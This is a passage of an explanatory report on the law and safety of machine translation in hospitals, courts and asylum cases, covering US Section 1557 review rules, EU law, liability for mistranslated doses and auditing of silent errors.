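A notice translated in advance by a human would solve most of this problem. It could explain that a machine is interpreting and can make mistakes that sound normal, where the audio goes, and how to ask for a human interpreter. The clinic could play a recording for patients who can't read. The notice should also explain what happens if a patient refuses, because a patient who thinks he will otherwise get no treatment doesn't have much of a choice.

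Some patients prefer a translation app to an interpreter. A sexual health adviser in Vieira's survey offered a telephone interpreter to a man who spoke good English, and he asked for Google Translate instead. He needed help with only a small part of the explanation and may not have wanted a stranger listening. Respecting that choice seems right, but it doesn't make the translation more accurate, so a patient's consent to using an app shouldn't count as consent to its errors.

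### The American rule on human review

The most specific rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. As of July 2026, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR) requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. Most discharge instructions would meet at least one of these conditions.

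The rule doesn't specify when the review must happen. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a law firm's summary of a letter from the US health department, gives the timing as "as soon as practicable". That seems to let a hospital send a patient home with an unreviewed translation. If so, the hospital needs a way to reach the patient if the reviewer finds a wrong dose.

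It is less clear how the review requirement applies to speech. The department's 2022 proposal defined machine translation as text-based but sometimes with audio input or output, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. A phone app that translates speech could fit that definition. But a reviewer would have to be present to check a spoken sentence before the patient hears it, and a qualified person who is present might as well interpret.

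A separate part of the rule, which matters more for conversations, requires providers to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs interpretation. The patient may decline, but the provider can't offer an app instead. In an emergency, staff may temporarily rely on a companion, even a child, while they find an interpreter, who must then confirm or supplement what was said. The rule has no matching exception for machines. A hospital could argue that using an app during the wait is one of the "reasonable steps" the rule requires, and its case would be stronger if an interpreter later checked the conversation.

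Dublin City University describes a prototype in which one AI agent translates a medical document, a second scores the translation and a third rewrites it. This may catch errors, but under the American rule a qualified human translator would still have to review the result.

Recent changes have left these duties in place. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the regulation that expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The other provisions remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The government's 2026 agenda includes another proposal on Section 1557, which is expected to concern sex discrimination, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Trump Administration Releases the Long Overdue 2026 Unified Agenda*.

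Federal agencies are moving in a different direction. An executive order of March 2025 made English the official language of the United States. That July, a Justice Department memo encouraged other agencies to consider AI and machine translation for people with limited English, as Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’* reports. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* stresses that neither the order nor the memo changes the duties of organisations that receive federal money, such as hospitals. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its language guidance for such organisations in July 2026 (AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026)). The law behind the guidance still applies, but organisations have less help in following it.

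The Justice Department holds that a challenge to an English-only rule needs evidence of intent to discriminate, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Guidance Directs Federal Agencies to Minimize Multilingual Services* (2025). The National Health Law Program (2025) counters that the health department's rules also prohibit unintentional discrimination. The difference matters for AI because a hospital that buys one app for every language probably doesn't intend to give Burmese speakers worse care than Spanish speakers.

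### EU law, courts and asylum

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include some systems that help judges interpret facts and law or help officials examine asylum claims, but interpreting and translation as such are not on the list. The Act's preamble even cites the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that can fall outside the high-risk class. That is reasonable for sorting files, but an asylum seeker's account of persecution may be the main evidence in the case.

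The Act also requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A patient listening to a phone usually knows this already. He also needs to know how often the system is wrong in his language, which the Act's disclosure duty doesn't cover.

In criminal cases, EU Directive 2010/64 gives suspects a right to interpretation good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and a right to complain if it isn't. But suspects can complain only about errors they notice. The EU's new asylum procedure regulation, which has applied since June 2026, gives better protection because officials must record the interview and the applicant must have a chance to correct mistranslations. An independent interpreter could later compare the recording with the official account.

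American rules assume a human interpreter. In cases that the federal government brings, judges must use a certified interpreter if one is reasonably available and another qualified interpreter if not. Asylum applicants who can't do their interview in English must bring their own interpreter, who has to be at least 18, a requirement that can't sensibly apply to software. Courts sometimes use machines anyway. Vieira quotes a 2017 ruling in which an American court used Google Translate to check Polish documents because the party that filed them had supplied no translation. The American Bar Association had warned courts in 2012 that machine translation was "unacceptably unreliable", but the technology has improved so much since then that the warning is a poor guide to its quality today.

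*Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting and is considering AI to reduce that cost. Routine letters would be a much safer place to start than testimony, because staff can have a translator check a machine-drafted letter before it goes out.

### Who answers for an error

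Suppose a clinician prescribes one tablet, an interpreting app says two in Spanish, and the patient takes an overdose. Her signed note records one tablet. In most legal systems, the patient's first claim would be against her or the hospital, because they owe him a duty of care. A court would probably focus on whether it was reasonable to use an unchecked app to explain a dose, since she could hardly be expected to notice a mistake in a language she doesn't speak.

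The clinician's signature shows that she accepted the English note, but it doesn't show that the patient heard the correct dose. If hospital policy makes clinicians responsible for all of the app's output, they take the blame for errors they can't detect. The hospital should share the responsibility because it chose the app, decided which languages to allow and determined how long an interpreter takes to arrive.

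Vendors usually try to limit their liability. Google's standard notice for products built on its translation service disclaims any warranty of accuracy or reliability. A disclaimer affects what the hospital can recover from the vendor, but it doesn't normally bind a patient who never agreed to it. The patient may still have trouble suing the vendor, because American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and he would have to prove that a defect caused his injury.

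The EU is making such claims easier. Its new product liability directive covers software, including AI, but only if it was placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Vendors can't use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. Courts can order them to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The patient still has to suspect that the translation was wrong before he can bring a claim.

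In the Portland case, the family could trace the interpreter's mistake because the ambulance visibly went to the wrong address, and they sought $3 million in compensation. A patient who takes two tablets because of an error in the app's output may think he misremembered the instructions, and the signed note will appear to confirm that he did. Without a record of the output, a court may be unable to determine whether the app or the patient was wrong. Hospitals that use these apps for instructions should therefore keep the original audio and the output for at least a short time, with the patient's permission.

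Lopez Vera wants health systems, vendors and regulators to share responsibility, with minimum standards and independent audits for high-stakes uses. Sharing it could also let each blame the others. A contract could reduce that risk by naming who keeps the recordings, who investigates a suspected error and who tells the patient.

### Why incident reports miss silent errors

Hospitals usually learn about safety problems from incident reports. For a translation error to appear in one, somebody has to notice that something went wrong, connect it with the translation and take the time to report it. Suppose a hospital uses an app for 10,000 conversations a year, and 3% of them contain a harmful error. If people notice one in ten of these errors, blame the translation for half of those and report a fifth of the rest, the numbers shrink quickly:

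| Stage | Errors |
|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 300 |
| Somebody notices a problem | 30 |
| Somebody connects it with the translation | 15 |
| Somebody reports it | 3 |

These numbers are invented, but the low reporting rate is realistic, since the physicians in San Francisco rarely sent comments about their AI scribe. Managers who see three reports from 10,000 conversations could easily conclude that the app is safe.

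The reports are also a biased sample of the errors, because people are more likely to report nonsense than a believable wrong dose. If the vendor uses the reports to decide what to fix, it may remove the odd wording that used to alert people and leave the plausible errors in place. The number of reports would then fall even if patients were no safer.

A sampled bilingual audit can find errors that nobody noticed at the time. The hospital records a random selection of conversations, with permission, and bilingual reviewers compare what each person said with what the app conveyed. In the same example, an audit of 200 conversations would find about six with a harmful error, twice as many as a year of reports. At half an hour per conversation, the review would take 100 hours.

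The result would still be rough, because six errors in 200 conversations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The uncertainty is much greater for less common languages. If only 20 of the conversations were in Somali and reviewers found no errors in them, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The hospital should therefore review extra conversations in less common languages, and extra ones about medicines or consent, then weight the results so the overall estimate stays accurate.

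Reviewers make mistakes too, so a second person should check some of their work without seeing the first verdict. The sample may also be biased if patients who refuse recording tend to have more sensitive conversations. Incident reports are still useful for catching rare failures that a sample of 200 would probably miss, such as an update that breaks one language.

The speed of review also matters, because if reviewers check a conversation within a day or two, staff may be able to call the patient, through an interpreter, before he has taken many of the wrong tablets.
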